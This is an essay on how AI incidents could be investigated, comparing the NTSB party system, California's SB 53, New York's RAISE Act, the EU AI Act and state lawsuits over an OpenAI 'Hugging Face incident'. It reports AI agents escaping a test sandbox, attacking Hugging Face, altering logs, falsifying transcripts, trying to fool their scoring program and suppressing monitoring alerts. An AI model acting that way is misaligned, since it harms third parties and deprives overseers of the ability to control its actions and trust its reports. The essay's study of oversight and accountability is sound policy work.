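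Parties to an NTSB investigation cannot send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Each representative signs a form certifying that they are there to help the investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit. The form also acknowledges that facts they learn may eventually be used in a lawsuit.

This arrangement favors manufacturers over victims' families. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers can examine the wreckage and check the factual reports, while experts working for the families have to wait for the public docket. The manufacturer's lawyers are also excluded from the investigation, but they work for the same company as the engineers who take part.

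In the late 1990s the NTSB asked the research institute RAND to examine this problem. RAND's study, *Safety in the Skies* (1999), concluded that the party system has built-in conflicts of interest, because the companies helping to find the cause of a crash are likely to be sued over it. RAND was most concerned about complex accidents in which the aircraft's design was in question. Investigators also most need the manufacturer's knowledge in those cases.

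RAND recommended that the NTSB draw more on independent experts at universities and government laboratories and strengthen its overworked staff, but it did not recommend abolishing the party system. The NTSB opened a training academy in 2003 and kept the party system. When it rewrote its investigation rules in 2017, long after RAND's study, it made clear that a party reviewing its own procedures because of an accident must tell the NTSB and share the findings. The company must identify any findings that are legally privileged, and the NTSB decides whether the investigation requires making them public.

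The manufacturer still helps to establish the facts, so the conflict RAND described remains. But the 2017 rule addresses a problem in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where outsiders never saw CrowdStrike's own conclusions. A party to an NTSB investigation would at least have had to show such findings to the investigator.

METR had to negotiate to join a company's inquiry, whereas under the party system, a party joins a government inquiry and has to follow the government's instructions. A developer's engineers would be just as useful under that arrangement, but they would no longer decide what everyone else could see.

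### Tesla and the car's data

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation, partly because it needed the company's help to decode the data the car had recorded.

Tesla started publishing that data within about a week. It announced that the car had warned the driver to hold the wheel earlier in the trip, and had not detected his hands on it for six seconds before the crash. The NTSB objected, because parties agree not to release information from an investigation without its approval. After Tesla made further statements blaming the driver, the NTSB removed it as a party in April. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice, because the rules would have stopped it from talking about Autopilot for more than a year.

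Tesla had a reasonable point about the delay, since the NTSB did not finish its investigation until February 2020 and other owners were using Autopilot in the meantime. But Tesla had selected the facts that made the driver look careless. The NTSB's preliminary report in June 2018 added that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that the car had sped up in the last three seconds without braking or trying to steer away.

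In its final report, the NTSB blamed both the car and the driver. Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier because of the system's limitations, and the driver had failed to react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also criticised Tesla's system for checking that drivers were paying attention.

The investigation continued after Tesla's removal, since the NTSB could still demand records from the company. But expulsion is an awkward punishment because, while the company loses its early view of the evidence, the investigators lose the willing help of the people who understand the product. The NTSB alone has the legal authority to decide how to extract data from a wrecked car, but that authority is of limited use if only the manufacturer can read the data.

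An AI agency would face the same problem with a developer's models and internal tools. It could subpoena millions of pages of transcripts and still need the developer to explain the labels in them. To be able to expel a developer, it would need staff who could read the transcripts and computers that could run the model without the developer's help.

### Boeing and the missing record

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 a few minutes after it took off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the plane to Alaska Airlines.

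Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory in September 2023 to allow a repair. Company rules required them to record this, but no record existed, so investigators could not look up who had done the work or whether anyone had checked it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators in March 2024 that Boeing had also been slow to provide the names of the people on its door team. Boeing said the factory's security video had been overwritten.

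Investigators cannot use a subpoena to get a record that nobody made. A duty to preserve evidence after an accident would also have come too late to save the video, which Boeing kept for only 30 days. Boeing already had a rule that would have produced the evidence investigators needed, but its workers did not follow it consistently, and neither the company nor the FAA had fixed the problem. AI developers would also need to record routine decisions, such as why somebody dismissed a monitoring alert, because nobody knows at the time which decision an investigator will later ask about.

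At a factory briefing in June 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public information about the investigation and speculated about the cause. Two days later the NTSB punished Boeing by barring it from seeing the information the NTSB produced in the investigation and from questioning witnesses at a hearing that August, though Boeing remained a party. The NTSB also subpoenaed Boeing to appear at the hearing and told the Justice Department about the briefing, for which Boeing apologised.

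This penalty was better than Tesla's because Boeing lost the benefits of taking part but still had to help. The NTSB was also annoyed that Boeing had described the investigation as a search for the person who did the work. It said it was looking for the probable cause, not an individual to blame.

The NTSB published its final report in June 2025, with 19 new recommendations. It attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and said that ineffective enforcement by the FAA had contributed. An investigator inside the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, might have found it harder to criticize the FAA.

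### The argument over no-blame investigations

Under the NTSB's rules, its investigations have no opposing sides and do not decide anyone's rights, liability or blame. Congress reinforced this with a law that bars people from using any part of a board report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident.

Courts enforce the ban. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington state excluded an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The ban covers only the report that contains the board's conclusions. Federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, define the investigators' factual reports separately, and plaintiffs can generally use those.

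The main argument for these rules is that they encourage candour. A mechanic who admits to skipping a step can explain that everyone on the shift skipped it because the instructions were confusing, and the company can then rewrite them. The rules also let the NTSB state its best explanation without having to prove it to a court's standard. If the report could decide a billion-dollar lawsuit, the companies would dispute its wording.

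But the law does not protect the mechanic very well. It keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits, while the mechanic's own words may appear in the docket, where plaintiffs and prosecutors can read them. After the door-plug accident, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, which gave Boeing's workers good reason to be careful about what they told the NTSB, whatever its intentions. Australia's cyber board offers stronger protection, because courts usually cannot admit the evidence that companies give it.

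In March 2024, NTSB chair Homendy said she was worried that the focus on names would discourage Boeing's workers from talking, and told her staff to protect their identities. Her instruction probably did more for the workers than the ban on using the final report. Nobody can say exactly how much more people tell a no-blame investigator, because nobody can run the same investigation twice under different rules.

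Another objection is that the NTSB does assign blame in practice. A finding that an accident was due to "Boeing's failure" is hard to read as anything but blame, and it can damage a company's reputation and share price. This weakens the claim that companies have nothing to fear, but a report without such findings would be useless. If OpenAI's managers ignored warnings, a no-blame report should include that fact, even if it omits their names and makes no finding on whether they were negligent.

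Because the NTSB's conclusions cannot be used in lawsuits, a family suing an airline may have to hire its own experts to prove something the agency has already established with public money. The NTSB's docket reduces this cost considerably because it contains the test results and interviews the agency relied on. An AI agency that banned the use of its conclusions but kept most of its evidence secret would be much less fair to victims.

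No-blame investigation depends on other bodies being able to assign blame. In aviation, regulators, prosecutors and courts do this, and similar authorities penalized Cruise. The arrangement would work badly for AI if only the no-blame agency had enough access to understand what had happened.

### What happens to the advice

The NTSB can recommend a change to anyone but cannot require it. Even so, it reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, some of which may stay open for years. Results also vary by industry. In 2025 the NTSB closed 25 aviation recommendations and judged the response to eight of them unacceptable.

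On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington as the jet approached Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. By March 7, investigators had found that a helicopter route ran too close to the path of planes using one of the runways. The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations before finishing its investigation, and it reports that the transportation secretary acted on them immediately.

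In early 2026 the NTSB published its final report on the collision, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The docket contained more than 19,000 pages of evidence. One recommendation concerned ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Most planes in busy airspace already had to send these signals but did not have to carry equipment to receive them. In a simulation, the receiving equipment would have warned the jet's crew about the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The NTSB had recommended this equipment before the accident.

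The ALERT Act, a House bill, was supposed to respond to the report. In February, all four members then on the board told lawmakers in a letter that they could not support the bill because it did not fully require the equipment (summarised in NTSB, 2026). They also published a comparison of the bill with their recommendations. The committees then met with the NTSB over several weeks and rewrote the bill. In March, the NTSB said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the actions in the new version would address its recommendations once completed.

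The NTSB got the text of a bill changed in about a month, even though it had no vote or veto. It succeeded because its evidence was public and lawmakers could see exactly where the bill fell short. An AI investigator that had to withhold most of its evidence would find it harder to persuade them.

The changes to the bill were not yet law, because the House and Senate still had to agree on one version. In September 2026 the victims' families were still urging Congress and regulators to do more, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates*. A long delay is harmful even when the technology is a radio receiver that already exists. It may be worse with AI, because a developer may have replaced the model, the safeguards and much of the staff before Congress finishes debating what went wrong.

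### Removing members and closing agencies

The NTSB has five seats. The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. By law, the president can remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

On May 5, 2025, the White House fired a board member, Alvin Brown, in a short email that gave no reason. Brown, a Democrat, sued. In Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025), his lawyers called the firing illegal and asked the court to let him resume his duties. According to Fortune (2025), the administration replied that the limits on removing members were unconstitutional and that the president should be able to choose his team at every executive agency. Brown, the board's only Black member, also alleged racial discrimination.

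The Senate confirmed his replacement, the American Airlines executive John DeLeeuw, by 50 votes to 45 in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). The vote followed party lines. DeLeeuw joined after the board had finished its report on the Washington collision, which involved an American Airlines flight, but his airline career could still create conflicts of interest in later cases.

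In March the White House fired another member, Todd Inman, accusing him of misconduct, which he denied. Funk (2026) reported in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* that the dismissal left the board short-staffed with more than 1,000 investigations open. The board had only three members for a few days, until DeLeeuw took office.

The courts then made such removals much easier to defend. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will. The Court reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president. It did not rule on the NTSB, but on October 31 a federal judge applied the decision to Brown's case and dismissed it. The judge held that NTSB members also exercise executive power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation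 Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The judge also rejected the discrimination claim but left Brown free to try to bring it again.

This is a serious problem for anyone designing an AI agency on the NTSB model. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court counts deciding cases within an agency as executive power, and the NTSB hears appeals from pilots and mariners who have lost their licences. An AI agency that only investigated might have a better argument for protecting its members from removal. But it would still need to issue subpoenas, and a court could easily see an order to a private company as executive power.

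The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can also limit a president's influence by requiring a quorum, a minimum number of members, before an agency acts, as it already does for the NTSB. This gives the Senate some control, because the president needs its approval to fill empty seats. But a president could also use the quorum rule to block an embarrassing finding. The NTSB's quorum is three, so one more dismissal in early March would have left the board unable to adopt a major report.

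So far the NTSB has kept working. After Brown's dismissal it finished the door-plug and Washington investigations, criticised the FAA in the first, and opposed a bill in a Republican-led House. The permanent staff who gathered the evidence in both investigations stayed when Brown left. The US cyber board had no comparable staff to continue its last investigation. More worryingly, the dismissals might lead a member who fears losing the job to ask for a milder sentence in a draft, which would be hard to see from outside.

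A government can also try to close the whole agency. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants much as the NTSB investigates crashes, and it cannot issue fines or regulations either. The first Trump administration proposed ending its funding several times, but Congress kept it open. In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated the work of two regulators and recommended policies it had no authority to enforce. Congress funded it again for 2026.

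An investigator should be separate from the regulators because they may have contributed to the accident. The argument about duplication misses this, but it is politically useful against a small agency. The Chemical Safety Board costs about $14 million a year, a tenth of the NTSB's normal budget, and is far less well known. A new AI agency would probably start closer to the chemical board's size, and its first reports would probably cover several very rich companies.

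## Reporting laws, subpoenas and lawsuits against AI developers

The United States has no accident investigator for AI, so after the Hugging Face incident, consumer protection officials, state attorneys general and members of Congress questioned OpenAI. Unlike METR and Redwood Research, they could use subpoenas. But they got little help from the new state laws on reporting AI incidents, because OpenAI probably did not have to report this one.

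### California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law relies on developers to manage the risks and disclose their evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, and government bodies then check what they say.

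The rules on incidents give the government very little to check. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
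- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

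Under SB 53, the developer must report the incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The office must review the report, but the law gives it no power to demand transcripts or question staff. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, for up to $1 million per violation.

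The public would not see the report either, because it is exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must send lawmakers an annual summary, but without company names, so a victim could still learn nothing from a report about its own case.

Some of SB 53's other duties may be more useful, because the attorney general can enforce them even when nobody has been hurt. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group had complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

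Large developers must also send the emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that this sort of rule gives companies a reason to skip some assessments or do them badly if the law sets no minimum standard for them.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired around the end of September, said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. This part of SB 53 might protect a researcher who took concerns about such a danger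 or breach to the attorney general, but probably not one who took them only to METR.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act defines an incident in nearly the same way but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting one. The European Union's AI Act works differently and has far higher fines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
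|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception of the developer | Nearly the same | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days |
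| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can investigate | The attorney general | The attorney general | The AI Office |

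New York's reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it is certain. The first report contains the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the new office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office uses this power well, New York could get a proper account of the cause, which California can't get from its form.

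The EU has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, and investigate them. A provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

This rule protects evidence that the American laws do not cover. If a developer retrains a faulty model to test a theory and keeps no copy of the original, nobody can repeat the test. The protection is limited because the provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their consent. It is also delayed, since EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

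OpenAI's models fall mainly under the rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The AI Office can demand documents and information from their developers. It can also evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts, and require access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses can face the same fine as one that breaks the main rules. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's late-2026 revenue, which was about $50 billion a year, would be $1.5 billion.

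No American authority has as clear a right to run a developer's model as the AI Office does. The Office has weaker powers to investigate people, because it cannot question staff under oath. It could learn a good deal about why an agent attacked, but it would have to rely on documents to learn why an employee let a test continue.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the incident

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out three of California's four categories of reportable incidents. The fourth depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to make them do so, and whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

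KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena make much the same point, but they thought the requirement of a higher catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet and concluded in July that OpenAI arguably did not have to report.

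Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services agreed, telling a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. But 16 days later, OpenAI and METR published reports showing that agents had tried to alter logs, had falsified parts of some transcripts, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program scoring their work. The evidence of deception is now much stronger than it was in early August. The link to a catastrophe is still uncertain, although hundreds of agents breaking into a company without human direction is at least some evidence for it.

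Arnold and Llerena argue that SB 53's underlying mistake is to require a report only once a developer has concluded that a model deceived it or that the danger has grown. A developer often cannot tell either until someone has investigated, and the purpose of a report should be to start that investigation.

If the reporting period had started with OpenAI's discovery on July 20, California's deadline would have been August 4. New York's would have been July 23 if its law had been in force and had covered the incident.

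The EU's rules come closer to covering the break-in. Under the code of practice that OpenAI has signed, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, so OpenAI's report would have been due by July 25. Developers are also expected to analyze the root cause and to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that an unreleased prototype did most of the damage. The AI Office could respond that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, had taken part. The EU could not yet impose fines under the Act in July.

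A report to California would have added little to what OpenAI published on July 21, since its blog post was already longer than the state's form requires. Mandatory reporting is more valuable when a developer has said nothing. OpenAI did not disclose its agents' use of a German wiki until outsiders found out, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that episode either.

A later case looks closer to the law's fourth category. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI sent one to California.

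OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, which the company opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). At the August hearing, the California lawmaker who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### The official investigations

On about August 3, attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion (summarized in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Such a letter is not a court order, but a company that deletes records after receiving it will find it very hard to persuade a judge that it did so innocently. The letter came two weeks after OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, so it could not preserve records that had already expired.

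The states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They had no immediate power to enforce the demand. Several authorities then began their own investigations or court action.

| Authority | What it can compel | What it can publish | Results by early December 2026 |
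|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers and testimony | Complaints and settlements; it normally keeps investigation files confidential | Demands to OpenAI, Anthropic and others; no published findings |
| Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee | Documents and testimony, if senators approve a subpoena | Almost anything it chooses | An open inquiry; no published findings |
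| California's attorney general | Documents and testimony, then more through a lawsuit | Mostly what it files in court | A lawsuit and a count of more than 80 incidents |
| Alabama's and Montana's attorneys general | Documents and testimony under state consumer law | Mostly what they file in court | Open investigations; no published findings |
| Florida's attorney general | Evidence through a lawsuit | Mostly what it files in court | A request to restrict new models |
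| FBI | Evidence through search warrants and, with prosecutors, grand jury subpoenas | Little unless prosecutors bring charges | No confirmed investigation |

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. This testimony could provide the sworn accounts from managers that METR never had. But the FTC is looking for violations of consumer law, so it could close the case without publicly explaining what caused the incident. It also can't normally fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company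 violates that order.

Congress has the greatest freedom to publish. A Senate committee can print internal messages in a report or read them aloud at a hearing, and Congress has long maintained that it need not accept claims of legal privilege. That would matter if OpenAI claimed privilege to withhold CrowdStrike's analysis. But Congress can only publish documents it has obtained, and Mission Local found in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

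Both Hugging Face and OpenAI said they had contacted law enforcement. The FBI declined to comment when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities (Combs, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Prosecuting anyone for hacking would be difficult because the main federal law generally requires a person to have intentionally gained access without permission, and no evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor might have an easier case if someone had lied to investigators or destroyed records, as the charge against Cruise showed.

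### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's investigation has produced the most so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened it in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

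METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a wider pattern. Within seven weeks of serving a subpoena, the state was able to publish a number suggesting that it was. This contrast is the best argument for compulsory powers in the case. The number warrants some caution because it comes from one side of a lawsuit and depends on what counts as losing control. It may count an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website the same as one that broke into a company.

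The subpoena was much less successful at getting the details. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's answers as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI company had identified.

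If the state's description is right, OpenAI gave three visiting researchers over a thousand raw transcripts but gave a state government mostly public material. The researchers had agreed to limits on scope and publication and could not sue, so a company might well find it safer to show its evidence to them. The difference in access also means that a subpoena does not guarantee better evidence than a company gives to researchers it invites, at least in the first few weeks.

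Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, but suing gave him another way to get the evidence and let him ask the court to change how OpenAI operates. The suit uses two broad laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's main company. The penalty would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, but it could be far larger if the court counted every Californian who received a misleading statement about safety.

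Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT to its users (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September the state tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety safeguards. That is a very strong remedy to seek before trial, and a judge would have to rule on it with less evidence than a full investigation would provide.

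### Discovery in private lawsuits

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Lawyers can request internal messages, require written answers and question witnesses under oath. In a case about the Hugging Face incident, lawyers could ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue on June 27, and ask their managers who had heard about it. A judge can order a company to comply and penalise it for hiding or destroying evidence.

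On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the technology.

Private groups have a harder task than the attorney general. To sue under California's unfair competition law, they must show that they lost money or property of their own. If they cannot, a judge may dismiss the case before they see any documents. Their suit also concerns the general danger of advanced AI, so the companies could argue that records of a particular test are irrelevant. A suit by Hugging Face would have neither problem, but the company has good commercial reasons not to sue OpenAI.

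Discovery in a lawsuit is a poor way to inform the public quickly. Cases can take years, judges often let companies mark evidence as confidential, and a settlement can end the case before any evidence comes out at trial. Lawyers choose their questions to win the case, so they may ignore a technical cause that doesn't help either side. Still, a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can question a developer's managers without first agreeing to the developer's terms.

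### The language of "rogue" agents

Investigators have to decide whether to start with the model or the company. Nguyen and colleagues argue that starting with the model helps the company. Once people call an agent "rogue", the agent seems to have made the decisions, and the main question becomes why it behaved as it did. That question is technical, new and hard for anyone but the developer to answer. The company can then argue that nobody could have foreseen the incident, which is a good defence against a negligence claim.

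They would treat the incident as an ordinary failure of safeguards. They say people at OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for certain work, saw warnings and restarted the tests. They count 64 days from May 26, their date for the first sighting of the message board, to July 29, when OpenAI found one last version of the research model still running. On July 23, three days after confirming its agents' role in the attack, the company had decided to shut these models down.

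Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the same language in July, Combs reported, because the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. A later report supports the focus on management. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported in late September that staff had warned of lax supervision of model tests, and that executives had dismissed their concerns to avoid delaying releases.

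Nguyen and colleagues are right that investigators should first ask who saw an alert and what that person did next. An official can establish these facts without determining a model's motives. Starting with them also makes it harder for a company to delay an inquiry by saying that the science is unfinished.

They go too far in treating questions about the model as a distraction. Evidence that a company's models often cheat and hide it can make the company's position worse, because it shows that the next incident was foreseeable. California's complaint uses the evidence this way, describing models that deceive their monitors and alleging that OpenAI knew this and developed them without adequate safeguards. The claim that no evidence suggests the agents were uncontrollable is also not very reassuring, because OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 after trying to fix the problem, and the agents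 were back online within about a day. Better supervision is the remedy if it alone would have stopped them, but if training had taught them to get round supervision, OpenAI has to change the training as well.

### Whether enforcement makes companies less candid

The main argument against these probes is that they discourage companies from disclosing information. OpenAI published a long technical report, let in outside researchers and disclosed further incidents, then faced more legal trouble than developers that had disclosed less. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. Employees who fear becoming witnesses have a similar reason to keep quiet.

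The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. OpenAI published its technical report five days after Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed more incidents in September, as the investigations spread. The threat of enforcement did not stop disclosure, but it may have affected what the companies disclosed, since they have said much more about their models than about their managers. They had reasons to do that even without a subpoena, so it is hard to know how much difference the investigations made.

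Arnold and Llerena suggest making honesty less damaging to developers through confidential reports and, in some cases, anonymous, combined figures. These would help regulators see trends, but anonymous figures would not help a victim find out who attacked it. Requiring every developer to report would address the unfairness more directly, since a company could no longer avoid attention by keeping quiet.

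The investigators have political interests too. Attorneys general in most states, including California, Alabama and Florida, are elected, and suing a famous company attracts attention. Some of their statements were careless. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although OpenAI had been testing it internally and never released it. Alabama's announcement accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight", although the state was only starting to investigate how much oversight there was.

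Political incentives do not make the cases baseless. Republican officials in Alabama, Florida and Montana pursued the same company as Bonta, a Democrat in California. Bonta sued two weeks after the November elections, when publicity helped him less. A court will also test the state's claims before it orders anything.

Federal enforcement depends more on the president. President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September, then signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on September 29, according to Lau and colleagues. The next day, news came out that the FTC was stepping up its investigation of some of the same companies. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove FTC commissioners at will, so the companies have reason to think a good relationship with the White House could help them.

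The elections will also change who leads the investigations. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, so Hawley, a Republican, will lose his chairmanship in January 2027. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised so many subpoenas that Congress would need "to plant new forests" (quoted in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Iowa, which had led the 15 states in demanding that OpenAI preserve its records. Bird's successor will decide whether to request those records.

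## Proposals for a standing investigator of AI incidents

In November 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, proposed a federal board to review both cyber and AI incidents. The last such board had had no members since January 2025. DiMolfetta reported on November 18 that lawmakers also wanted safeguards for the AI agents federal agencies use, and closer coordination between technology companies and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. On the same day, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee announced legislation to modernise the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity work, according to the committee's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page.

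The old board sat inside DHS, which dismissed all its members at once. If Congress puts the new board there too, it will matter a lot who can remove its members and whether it can compel companies to hand over evidence. Support from both parties helps because the bill would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, so the 2026 bills may matter mostly as drafts.

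### A board to investigate hacks by AI agents

In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could be from one party, according to Johnson (2026) in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.

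The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. It could also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault.

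This investigator would be close to a small version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It could have filled the biggest gap in the Hugging Face investigations by summoning OpenAI's on-call staff to explain why they let a suspicious test continue.

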